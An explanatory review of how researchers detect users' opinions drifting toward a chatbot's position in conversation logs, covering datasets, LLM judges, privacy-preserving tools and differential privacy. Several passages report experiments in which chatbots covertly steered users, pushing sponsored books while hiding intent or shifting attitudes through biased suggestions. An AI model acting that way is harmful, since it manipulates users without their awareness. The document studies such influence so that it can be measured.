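# Detecting Stance Drift in Chatbot Conversation Logs

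## What stance drift is and why it is looked for in chat logs

Stance drift is a change in the position a chatbot user expresses on a question, over one conversation or many. Researchers care most about drift toward the model, in which the user's stated view moves toward a position the chatbot gave earlier. They look for it in chat logs, the stored text of conversations with systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, because users may never notice the change and so never mention it.

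An invented conversation shows what such drift might look like. A tenant tells a chatbot that rents in the city are out of control and asks for help with a letter urging the council to cap increases at 3 percent a year. The chatbot drafts the letter, then adds that caps tend to shrink the supply of rental housing and that allowing more construction would be better policy. "But people are being pushed out now," the tenant writes. The chatbot concedes the point about sitting tenants, then describes landlords who responded to a cap by selling their flats to owner-occupiers. The tenant replies, "Ok, fair point. Maybe a cap isn't the way to go. Can you redo the letter so it asks for more building?"

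Over three messages, the tenant appears to go from supporting rent control to doubting it. The text is consistent with five explanations. The replies may have persuaded the tenant, as much through their confident tone and their choice of which effects to mention as through the merits of the case. Or the tenant may have learned something. A person who had never considered that landlords can take flats off the rental market now has a reason to reconsider, and would have had the same reason after reading it in a newspaper. These two explanations can overlap, and telling them apart requires criteria that a transcript doesn't supply. "Ok, fair point" may also be politeness, the sort of thing people write to end a disagreement with someone who has just done them a favour. The tenant may have been testing an argument and wanted to see the opposing letter before sending the original. Or the tenant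 may have been undecided from the start, and the first message sounded firmer than the tenant's view because a letter to a council has to ask for something. It would help to know which letter, if either, the tenant sent, but the log ends before that.

### Stance and belief

A stance is the position a person expresses toward a stated claim or proposal, as a reader can infer it from their words. A belief is what the person holds to be true or right, whether or not they say so. This is close to the usual definition in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as the attitude of taking something to be the case, whether or not the person is thinking about it at the time. The definition used here adds "or right" because a view on rent control is partly a view about what a city ought to do.

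A stance needs a target. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition, and distinguishes it from sentiment, the positive or negative feeling in the text. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" answers a proposition without showing whether the voter is thrilled or resigned. The tenant's complaint that rents are out of control expresses strong feeling but doesn't yet say whether rents should be capped. Whether the tenant's stance drifted also depends on the proposition chosen. The tenant has retreated from "the council should cap rent increases at 3 percent a year" but still holds the same position on "the council should do something about rents".

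In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions from several disciplines and concluded that a stance is generally a public statement of an evaluation, an attitude is a private one, and the two are imperfectly related. Aldayel and Alokaili (2025) make a similar distinction for conversations in *EMBRACE*, where they describe a stance as something an observer can see, which may reflect the speaker's opinion or may just be a product of the situation. Politeness toward a chatbot would be an example of a stance produced by the situation.

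Some evidence on the gap comes from Twitter, not from chatbots. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared tweets with survey answers from the same 1,129 people about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines. The researchers who labelled the tweets often identified a person's stance correctly when the survey answers were firmly for or against, but almost never when they were neutral, on any of the four topics. Part of the reason is that the neutral category was broad enough to include someone "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated, but that breadth makes the result more relevant to drift. People with mild or mixed views evidently write sentences that look like positions. A tenant who leans slightly toward a cap at noon and slightly against it ten minutes later has barely changed their mind, yet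 could have written every word of the invented conversation.

### Drift within a session and across sessions

A session here is one conversation, from the user's first message to the last. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a session as an uninterrupted period of conversing with a chatbot, so a chat reopened after a week would be one session by the first definition and two by the second. The tenant's change of position is drift within a session. Drift across sessions could be a letter in favour of the cap in March, questions about recipes and a broken boiler in April, and a passing remark in June that rent control never works. To detect it, a researcher needs a linked history, meaning several sessions known to come from the same person.

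Drift within a single session is easier to trace to its cause, because little time passes in which a news story or a talk with a neighbour could change the person's mind, and everything the chatbot contributed is in the same file. But a change that appears ten minutes after an argument may be gone by the evening. A change that appears months later, in a conversation about something else, is better evidence of a lasting shift but much weaker evidence of what caused it.

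Elapsed time can also change what a set of messages means. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who raises signs of mental health trouble ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but it may point to a higher-risk pattern if it is spread over ten weekly sessions. Their main concern is persuasion that takes place gradually over many sessions, which they consider harder to detect than a manipulative reply in a single one. Researchers are often unable to look for it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, but privacy restrictions prevented them from following users from one conversation to the next, a limitation they call consequential.

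Nobody can read 1.5 million conversations, so studies on this scale rely on an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label conversations according to written criteria. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes a judge for stance change. The researchers cut each participant's conversation into overlapping pieces, each consisting of a user message, the model's reply and the next user message. They gave GPT-4.1 all of a participant's pieces together and told it to label each one "agree" if the later user message had moved toward agreement with the motion under discussion, "disagree" if it had moved further into disagreement, and "same" if it had not moved. In the tenant's conversation, with the cap as the motion, such a judge would presumably label the protest about people being pushed out "same" and the request to redo the letter "disagree". Since the chatbot's replies opposed the cap,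 that "disagree" would count as drift toward the model. If the replies had favoured the cap, the same label would have meant drift away from the model, so a study of influence has to code the chatbot's position as well as the user's.

LLM judges make mistakes, so researchers usually check their labels against human ones. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade conversations on four-step scales from "none" to "severe", and report that over 95 percent of its grades fell within one step of the human grade. This standard is loose, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one step of every human grade except "severe".

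### Why researchers turn to logs

Asking people whether chatbots have changed their views will miss any influence they didn't notice, and so will relying on complaints. Several experiments suggest that people often don't notice.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers pick an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent of participants picked one. With a chatbot told to push sponsored titles, 61.2 percent did, and only 22.3 percent of that group reported noticing any bias or steering. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer participants picked a sponsored title (40.7 percent), but fewer also reported noticing bias or steering (14.6 percent).

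*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions with an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favored one side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved toward the assistant's side, and most of them were unaware of the bias or its effect on them. Warning them about the bias, before or after, made no difference to the effect.

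Other evidence is more mixed. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports that most participants rated manipulative chatbots as helpful, at rates "comparable to the neutral agent". In the financial scenarios, 86.8 and 78.9 percent did so for two manipulative versions, against 97.5 percent for the neutral one, so "comparable" understates the second version's gap of nearly 19 points. More than a quarter of the people who used that version also mentioned, unprompted, signs of an ulterior motive. So some people do notice, and how many probably depends on the topic and how they are asked. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants moved their rankings closer to the one the AI was promoting while their ratings of the AI stayed much the same, so a company tracking only satisfaction scores would have missed the shift. But when asked directly about influence,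 participants who had received replies tailored to their context did report feeling more influenced.

Ratings from ordinary use also support this. Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values got a thumbs up less often, which makes sense because those signs included expressions of regret. People mark a conversation down when they realise that something went wrong, so they have no reason to if they still think the false belief is true.

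Another weakness of surveys is that they rarely cover ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in their field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that nearly all the earlier evidence comes from studies that paid people to discuss a set political topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The tenant, by contrast, had no assigned topic and only wanted a letter, but the chatbot included an argument about housing supply in its help.

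Logs record what people did for their own reasons. They can also turn up problems that nobody thought to test for. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) argue for studying logs on this ground, because tests before a model's release can only check for problems that the testers think to look for. Clio is a system that Anthropic built to summarise patterns across large numbers of conversations without human reviewers reading the raw text. Someone designing persuasion tests might well have covered elections and vaccines but never thought of letters to a council.

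### What logs lack, and the chain of inference

An ordinary log lacks a measure of the user's belief before and after the conversation, which an experimenter would insist on. The participants in *Beyond One-Way Influence* wrote down their opinion at the start and again at the end, whereas the tenant's log opens with a request for a letter and closes with a request for another. Without that measure, a reader can miss real drift as easily as see drift that didn't happen. If the tenant had read the first reply, changed their mind and closed the window, the log would still show a supporter of rent control whose view never moved. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that users may have a state of mind they don't voice.

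Chat logs also lack a comparison group of similar people who talked to a different chatbot, to a friend, or to nobody. Without one, it's hard to know how much users' stances would have shifted anyway. Aldayel and Alokaili coded users' stances by their place in the conversation, in both chatbot logs and dialogues between humans, and found expressions of agreement and neutrality in the later parts of both. The conversations were short and the study concentrated on toxic content, so the finding may not apply to housing policy. Still, if people tend to move toward agreement by the end of a conversation whoever they are talking to, a user who ends up agreeing with a chatbot is weak evidence that chatbots have any special effect.

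Judging a chatbot's influence from stored text therefore takes several inferences, each of which can fail separately. Researchers have to obtain records, and the people in them may be unlike chatbot users in general. Protecting their privacy may mean removing details that reveal what they thought, or cutting the connection between one session and the next. A human or an LLM judge then has to code a stance from each message, and might mistake a request for a redrafted letter for a statement of conviction. The coded stances have to differ by more than two readings of an unchanged person would by chance. The change in words has to reflect a change in belief, which it won't if the tenant was being polite. The chatbot has to have caused that change, rather than the article about housing shortages that the tenant read that morning. Even then, someone has to judge whether the change was good or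 bad, because a tenant who dropped the cap after learning an accurate and relevant fact about housing supply has arguably been well served. Getting one step right doesn't secure the others, so a perfect judge of stance could establish that the tenant's words changed direction without ruling out any of the five accounts of the conversation.

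## Which conversation records exist and whom they represent

To tell whether the tenant's view on rent caps had really changed, a researcher would want the tenant's other conversations with the chatbot, survey answers on rent control from before and after, and some reason to think the tenant resembles other users. None of the four main kinds of record provides all three.

| Kind of record | How a conversation gets in | Link between one person's sessions | Survey answers from the same people | Who is over-represented |
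|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Someone uses the product | Yes, through the account, though privacy rules may stop analysts from using it | Only if the company runs a survey | One company's customers |
| Company data that outsiders see as totals | The company draws a random sample of its logs | No | No | The same customers, minus any accounts the company leaves out |
| Public collections | A user agrees to recording on a public site, or publishes a link | Weak or absent | No | People trying out models, and conversations worth showing to others |
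| Donated histories | A user downloads their history and hands it over | Yes | Yes, if the researchers ask | Frequent users who will part with their chats for a few dollars |

### Company logs and the Anthropic pilot

Companies hold the fullest records and can also survey their users. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI offered some users an 11-question pop-up survey and linked the answers to each user's internal identifier, so the researchers could compare users' answers with how they used the product. The survey was mainly about whether ChatGPT felt more like a tool or a companion. The same method would work for asking users about rent control in March and again in June, although people who answer pop-ups are a self-selected group, and some might question why a chatbot company is asking about their politics.

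Outside researchers can rarely study chatbot conversation logs. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three research groups designed studies of Claude conversations and the company carried them out. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as the first time, to the company's knowledge, that outside researchers have run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Each group wrote a list of questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May using Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. The groups received categories and percentages but no conversations.

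Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people divide work with Claude. It found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations, and set the direction in nearly three-quarters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time coding agents save. Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using Claude, and its early results link refusals and disagreement by Claude to pushback from users.

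None of the three studies tracked users' opinions. Oxford's came closest because it recorded whether users pushed back, which would presumably include the tenant's "But people are being pushed out now." However, an objection halfway through a conversation doesn't show what the user thought at the end.

A fourth group could perhaps use the same arrangement to look for drift within a session. It couldn't look for drift across sessions, because each study drew its own random sample, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company would have to revisit its privacy assessment before supporting research that follows people over time. The samples also left out business accounts and customers who reach Claude through their own software.

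Even within a session, the questions would need careful wording. The appendix gives the example of asking Claude to infer every user's attitude toward running. Claude will infer one whether or not the conversation supports it, and may decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. The appendix therefore recommends allowing an explicit "n/a" answer. Without that option, a question about rent control would fill the results with stances that nobody had expressed. Mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading categories.

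The groups could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which reviewed their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, so it had more say over who could ask questions than over what they found.

### Whether EU law requires companies to look

Only the companies can connect sessions on a large scale, so it matters whether any law requires them to. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help providers comply. The code includes harmful manipulation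 among these risks and calls for providers to keep monitoring their models after release.

These rules don't require providers to measure whether users' opinions change. A provider could plausibly satisfy them by testing how persuasive a model is and then watching for reports of harm, but a tenant who changes their mind about rent caps and is happy with the new letter won't report anything.

### Public collections

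Anyone can download the three large public collections, WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) combines them into 4.3 million conversations and explains how each collection was gathered. WildChat supplies 3.2 million, from public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to have what they typed recorded and released. LMSYS-Chat-1M supplies just under a million. These conversations, mostly from 2023, took place on a demonstration page and on Chatbot Arena, a free site where visitors compare models. ShareChat's 129,000 are conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants made public through share links.

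How a conversation was collected affects what a stance in it is likely to mean. A visitor to Chatbot Arena who says that taxes are theft may believe it, or may want to see which of two models objects. People who publish their conversations usually choose ones that they find interesting or that make them look good, so they may leave out those in which a chatbot talked them out of a strongly held opinion.

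Public collections are also poorly suited to studying drift across sessions. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of WildChat with 4.7 million conversations and 2.6 million users, and found that nearly 95 percent of the users had only one conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Some of these users may not be individual people. The mean is 1.8 conversations per user with a standard deviation of about 248, which is possible only if at least one user had more than 34,000 conversations. Over the two years or so that the service ran, that is more than 40 a day, which looks more like a script or a shared connection than one person.

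### Donated histories

Karnam and colleagues got longer records by asking people for their ChatGPT histories. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and accepted only users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their files from OpenAI, then uploaded them for $5, with smaller payments for a survey and optional extras. The dataset, InVivoGPT, holds 138,000 conversations from 300 people, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. The average participant contributed 461 conversations over almost two years.

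Collection by this method began only in July 2025, so donors presumably wrote much of the material without expecting a researcher to read it. This avoids a problem that Mitchell and colleagues raise about controlled studies, where people may talk to a chatbot differently because they know someone is logging their conversations. WildChat's users also knew that their conversations were logged.

The donors are a narrow group. About 61 percent were men, only four of the 300 were 65 or older, and 60 percent said they preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. The activity thresholds also excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT, distrusted it and stopped using it. People who distrust chatbots are probably harder for a chatbot to persuade, so drift among these donors would probably overstate drift among everyone who has used one.

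Many people also refuse to donate. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) uses another collection of ChatGPT histories from Prolific. Of 2,884 participants, 767 (27 percent) completed the study and donated. The researchers later recontacted those 767 and obtained 425 histories for the follow-up. Nobody can compare the donated histories with the withheld ones, but people are probably less willing to share arguments about immigration than recipe questions.

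InVivoGPT includes a survey covering how often and for what purposes people used chatbots, along with demographic details. It didn't cover their opinions on topics they might have discussed with ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a change in a donor's words matched a change in belief. Mitchell and colleagues call for collecting conversations together with measurements of the people having them.

Karnam and colleagues measured who steers the conversation. The share of conversations in which the participant followed at least one suggestion from the model rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent over the period. This is a large change in behaviour but not necessarily in opinion, since even accepting an offer to turn a letter into bullet points counts as following a suggestion. Other researchers won't be able to recode the conversations for stance, because the team has promised not to share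 them and to delete them within three years of the project's end. A second paper, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), studies ChatGPT's memory using 80 of the same 300 people, so it doesn't add a new group of donors.

### How often people state a position

Most conversations with chatbots are not about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, reports on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

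On Election Day the first two figures rose to about 10 percent and more than 5 percent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters often know little beforehand. A rent cap on the ballot in the tenant's city might have produced many such requests. But when a voter arrives with no opinion and forms one during the conversation, the log contains no earlier stance from which to measure drift.

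These percentages depend heavily on what counts as politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's topic totals for April and May 2026 and put politics at about half a percent of US conversations, less than a tenth of Anthropic's October figure. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the political share rose by about a fifth in states that held primaries in May, but most of it probably comes from the different definitions. Free Systems counted conversations whose main topic was politics and public records, while Anthropic counted any that touched on public policy or social issues, including requests for help with government services.

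Zu also uses a broad definition, counting a conversation as political if at least one user message is. By this definition, 3.3 percent of conversations in WildChat, 3.9 percent in LMSYS-Chat and 18.7 percent in ShareChat are political. Most of these can't be used to study drift because the user never takes a side. About 65 percent of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, and only 9.4 percent offered an opinion or argument. An explicit stance appeared in 8.2 percent of the political conversations in WildChat, 10.6 percent in LMSYS-Chat and 27.8 percent in ShareChat, where users had chosen to let others read their conversations.

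Events also change who expresses a stance. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, the share of US political conversations containing a stance rose by 8.5 percentage points, with no clear change elsewhere. A researcher who compared the average stance before and after the announcement would be comparing different sets of speakers, and could find a shift in opinion even if nobody had changed their mind.

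### How many sessions could show drift on one policy

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many sessions in a million could show drift on a single policy, such as capping rents. A session qualifies only if it is political, the user states a position, the position is about that policy, and the user states it at least twice with the chatbot taking a side in between. The estimate is a million multiplied by the four corresponding shares.

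| Step | Cautious share | Sessions left | Generous share | Sessions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches on politics | 3.3% (WildChat) | 33,000 | 5.75% (Claude.ai) | 57,500 |
| User states a position | 8.2% (WildChat) | 2,700 | 8.2% (WildChat) | 4,700 |
| Position is about this policy | 1% (assumed) | 27 | 5% (assumed) | 236 |
| Stated twice, with the chatbot taking a side in between | 10% (assumed) | 3 | 30% (assumed) | 71 |

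The last two rows are guesses. One percent for a single policy seems reasonable because the policy and legislation category, which covers every country and issue, accounts for only 18.7 percent of WildChat's political conversations. Ten percent for a repeated position reflects the length of WildChat conversations, which average 1.7 user messages, so many end before the user could revise anything. Political conversations tend to run longer, which is one reason this guess is higher than the one for a single policy. The first row may be too high, since human coders rejected nearly a quarter of the messages that Zu's classifier had labelled political in a test sample.

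So between three and 71 sessions in a million could show drift on rent caps, though only some of them would. At the lower rate, all the WildChat conversations that Zu analysed would contain about nine such sessions. A sample of 250,000 conversations, the size Anthropic gave each outside group, would contain between one and 18.

Even in InVivoGPT's linked histories, few donors would have returned to the same policy months later. At WildChat's rates, the average donor would have stated a political position, on any subject, in one or two of their 461 conversations. The true number may be higher because these donors had longer conversations. Researchers might do better with health and finance, the two most common topics in InVivoGPT at 10.1 and 9.4 percent of conversations. A view on whether a supplement works or whether to buy a flat is also a stance, and people may have more reason to come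 back to it.

Rarity is much less of an obstacle for the largest companies. Zu cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. At six user messages per conversation, as in InVivoGPT, that is about 3 billion conversations a week. Even at the cautious rate, about 8,000 of them would be usable sessions on rent caps.

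## Analysing conversations without exposing the people in them

Only a few companies hold enough conversations to study drift on a single policy, and most of the people who wrote those conversations didn't expect anyone else to read them. The usual compromise is to have a model read the text and release only statistics. The best documented such system is Clio, the tool used in Anthropic's pilot.

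### How Clio works

Clio first collects several facts about each conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. A simple program supplies some of them, such as the number of messages. A model supplies the rest by answering set questions, such as what the user wants done. The model is told to leave out names and anything else that could identify someone, so the tenant's conversation might become "the user wants help revising a letter to a city council about rents".

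Clio then groups similar facets. It converts each facet into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It then runs k-means, an algorithm that sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each to the cluster with the nearest centre. A large run can produce thousands of clusters. Clio drops any that contain too few conversations or accounts.

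For each cluster that remains, a more capable model reads a sample of the facets and writes a title and a short description, again under instructions to leave out private details. Another model then audits the descriptions, scoring each from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could identify nobody), and Clio removes those that score too low.

When Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on 5,000 conversations, it gave about 10 percent of the raw text one of the two lowest scores. That share fell to 1.5 percent after the first step, and no cluster description scored below 4. They also tested accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

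The accuracy test covered only topics. To detect drift, the model must compare the beginning of a conversation with the end, and the closest evidence on that is less reassuring. People who checked 200 of the summaries judged 96 percent accurate, but the main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. A summary could easily omit a remark about rent control made halfway through a long session.

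### Asking Clio about drift

Clio doesn't need clusters for multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic, it simply counts the answers. A researcher interested in rent caps could therefore ask four questions about every conversation:

1. Does the user say at least twice whether the city should cap rents?
2. What is the user's first position (for, against, mixed, or n/a)?
3. Which side does the chatbot take between the user's first and last statements?
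4. What is the user's last position?

For the tenant, the answers would be "yes", "for", "against" and "against", which together indicate drift toward the model. The researcher would need to count how often each combination occurs, because separate totals for each question could hide all the movement. For example, if half the users supported a cap at the start and half at the end, it could be that nobody moved or that everybody switched sides.

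Combinations of categories are often too rare to publish. Anthropic withholds any category or overlap between categories that contains too few users. On the estimate given earlier, a sample of 250,000 conversations would include between one and 18 in which drift on rent caps could show up. Even a single topic can be rare. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for would make up at most 25 conversations in Anthropic's midterms sample.

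If the minimum were 50, a researcher would have to process between 700,000 and 17 million conversations to find 50 usable ones on rent caps, then divide those between people who changed their stance and people who didn't. Cost wouldn't prevent this, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, which puts 17 million at roughly $8,000. Pooling conversations about all policies would also produce larger groups, but it wouldn't show whether people had changed their stance on rent caps or on abortion.

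The researcher also could not find out how many of the sessions labelled as drift contained only a polite "fair point" rather than a change of stance. Researchers in the pilot could test their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but Anthropic found that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data.

### Why drift is harder to study privately than topics

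The first message often shows what a conversation is about, but measuring drift also requires the later messages, which tend to contain more private information. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had shared through public links. About 8 percent contained private disclosures, most often details that identified the user or their location. The disclosure rate in conversations of more than 15,000 characters was 2.5 times that in short ones, and in longer conversations 60 percent of the disclosures came in the final quarter.

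Some of the difference between long and short conversations must arise because long ones contain more text in which to disclose something, but that doesn't explain why disclosures cluster near the end. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may gradually become less careful. People may also add personal details when a task is nearly finished, as the tenant would when putting a name and address on the letter. In both cases, the messages that show the user's final position are in the part of the conversation most likely to identify the user.

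Measuring drift across sessions also requires linking each user's conversations, which can reveal their politics even if they never discuss politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to guess whether about 2,000 Reddit users were Democrats or Republicans. They scored the guesses with F1, an accuracy measure on which random guessing would get about 0.5 and perfect guessing 1. GPT-4o scored 0.606 using a user's comments from a single non-political community, and 0.799 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses across all of a user's non-political communities.

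These users were easier to classify than most people, because the researchers had picked them for being popular in a partisan community. On Debate.org, where users had stated their own party, combining texts helped much less, raising the score from about 0.62 to 0.685. But combining texts helped in both cases, so removing names from a linked history wouldn't remove the clues to its author's politics.

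Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveals political opinions or health, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research with legal safeguards. The regulation doesn't cover truly anonymous statistics, but to produce them an LLM judge must first label each conversation "for" or "against" while the text is still linked to an identifiable account. Studying conversations about supplements or diets instead of politics could bring researchers under the rule on health data.

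Mollaeefar and colleagues left political opinions out of their count because people rarely state them directly and judging them from context is too subjective. Their 8 percent figure therefore excludes the information that a study of drift is meant to collect.

Consent is one way to get linked histories lawfully. Anthropic tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude and compare their answers across studies to see how their views change. The interview answers could supply the measure of belief that logs lack, but only for people willing to be interviewed.

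### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions and on minimum cluster sizes that somebody has to choose. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are difficult to apply because Clio's output is free text. By a formal guarantee, most researchers mean differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published results.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, with some randomness added. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

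Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, at ε = 1 about 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often around one in 100,000.

Suppose a researcher gives each person one drift score, from −1 for moving fully away from the chatbot's position to 1 for moving fully toward it, and wants to publish the mean for n people. Changing one person's score from −1 to 1 changes the mean by 2/n. This maximum change is the sensitivity of the mean. The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, so at ε = 1 it is 2/n.

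With 10,000 people, the noise scale is 0.0002. If the true mean were 0.02, a slight drift toward the model, the published mean would be within 0.001 of it more than 99 percent of the time. With 100 people, the noise scale is 0.02, as large as the drift. The published mean would then be negative about 18 percent of the time, making it look as if people had moved away from the model.

Privacy noise usually adds less error to a mean than sampling does. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sampling error for 100 people is 0.05, compared with about 0.03 for the noise. For 10,000 people the figures are 0.005 and 0.0003. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n and sampling error in proportion to 1/√n, so sampling error is larger in any group of more than about 30 people. The privacy loss grows when researchers publish many results about the same people, because the epsilons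 add up. Twenty means at ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 20.

Counting sessions privately is much harder, because one person may contribute many of them. If each person contributes one session, changing that person's data changes the number of sessions with drift by at most 1, and the noise has a scale of 1. If one person may contribute 461 sessions, as the average InVivoGPT donor did, the scale has to be 461, which is enough noise to obscure a true count of 300.

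An analyst could keep the noise small by protecting each session instead of each person. The analyst could then still report ε = 1, but the guarantee for someone with 461 sessions would be as weak as ε = 461. A better approach would be to average each person's sessions into one score, as in the first example, or to use at most, say, five sessions per person. A limit of five would discard most of what the heaviest users wrote, and they are the people a chatbot has had the most chances to influence.

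### Urania and SHIP

Two systems from Google Research apply differential privacy to chatbot conversations. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a simplified version of Clio so that its privacy doesn't depend on a model following instructions. It first clusters the conversations with an algorithm that adds noise to the cluster centres. It then counts the conversations nearest to each centre, adds noise to the count, and skips any cluster whose noisy count is too low.

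Urania samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. The model that writes the cluster's description is given only these keywords, so it can't repeat anything a user typed. The epsilons of the steps add up, so if the clustering has an epsilon of 2 and the cluster sizes and keywords have 1 each, the whole procedure has an epsilon of 4.

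The descriptions are vaguer as a result. "Rent control", "landlord" and "letter" show what people talked about but not whether anyone changed their mind. A researcher could add "changed position" to the list of keywords, but the noise sometimes puts the wrong keywords into a description. Urania gives random keywords to an empty cluster that happens to pass the size test. Its guarantee protects each conversation rather than each person, so it is weaker for frequent users.

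*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suits the study of drift better because it starts from the analysts' questions. A model identifies which attributes of a conversation the questions depend on. SHIP then builds a set of categories for each attribute, drawing on both noisy counts of what appears in the data and a model's suggestions, and sorts every conversation into those categories. Finally, it generates a synthetic table whose rows describe invented conversations but preserve the main relationships between attributes in the real ones.

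For rent caps, the attributes could be the user's first position, the chatbot's position and the user's last position. Because the table keeps these together, it could distinguish a population in which nobody changed position from one in which everybody switched sides. Asking the model to label the direction of change would probably work better, since the table would then need to preserve the link between only two attributes, topic and direction of change.

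Chen and colleagues tested SHIP on WildChat by having an AI agent answer questions using only the released output. On questions with definite answers, the agent was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate with SHIP than with the best competing method. SHIP was still weak on questions about long sequences in which users switch between topics. A user's linked history can switch in this way, moving from a rent cap to recipes to a broken boiler and back to rent control, so SHIP looks more promising for detecting drift within a session than across sessions.

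### What has leaked from cluster summaries

Differential privacy makes results less precise, so its value depends on how badly simpler protections fail. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested whether summaries repeat identifying details. He planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, grouped the conversations into 54 clusters, and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it. The summaries repeated only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings, but one leaked detail is enough to expose someone, and 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one.

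Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran a filter to remove identifying strings. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The zero is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because the filter included patterns written to catch the planted strings. The 50 clusters that leaked are also weak evidence about Clio, which doesn't quote conversations. The threshold is more relevant to drift research. It counted conversations rather than people, so one person with 25 sessions on rent control could fill a cluster alone. Clio guards against this by also requiring a minimum number of accounts.

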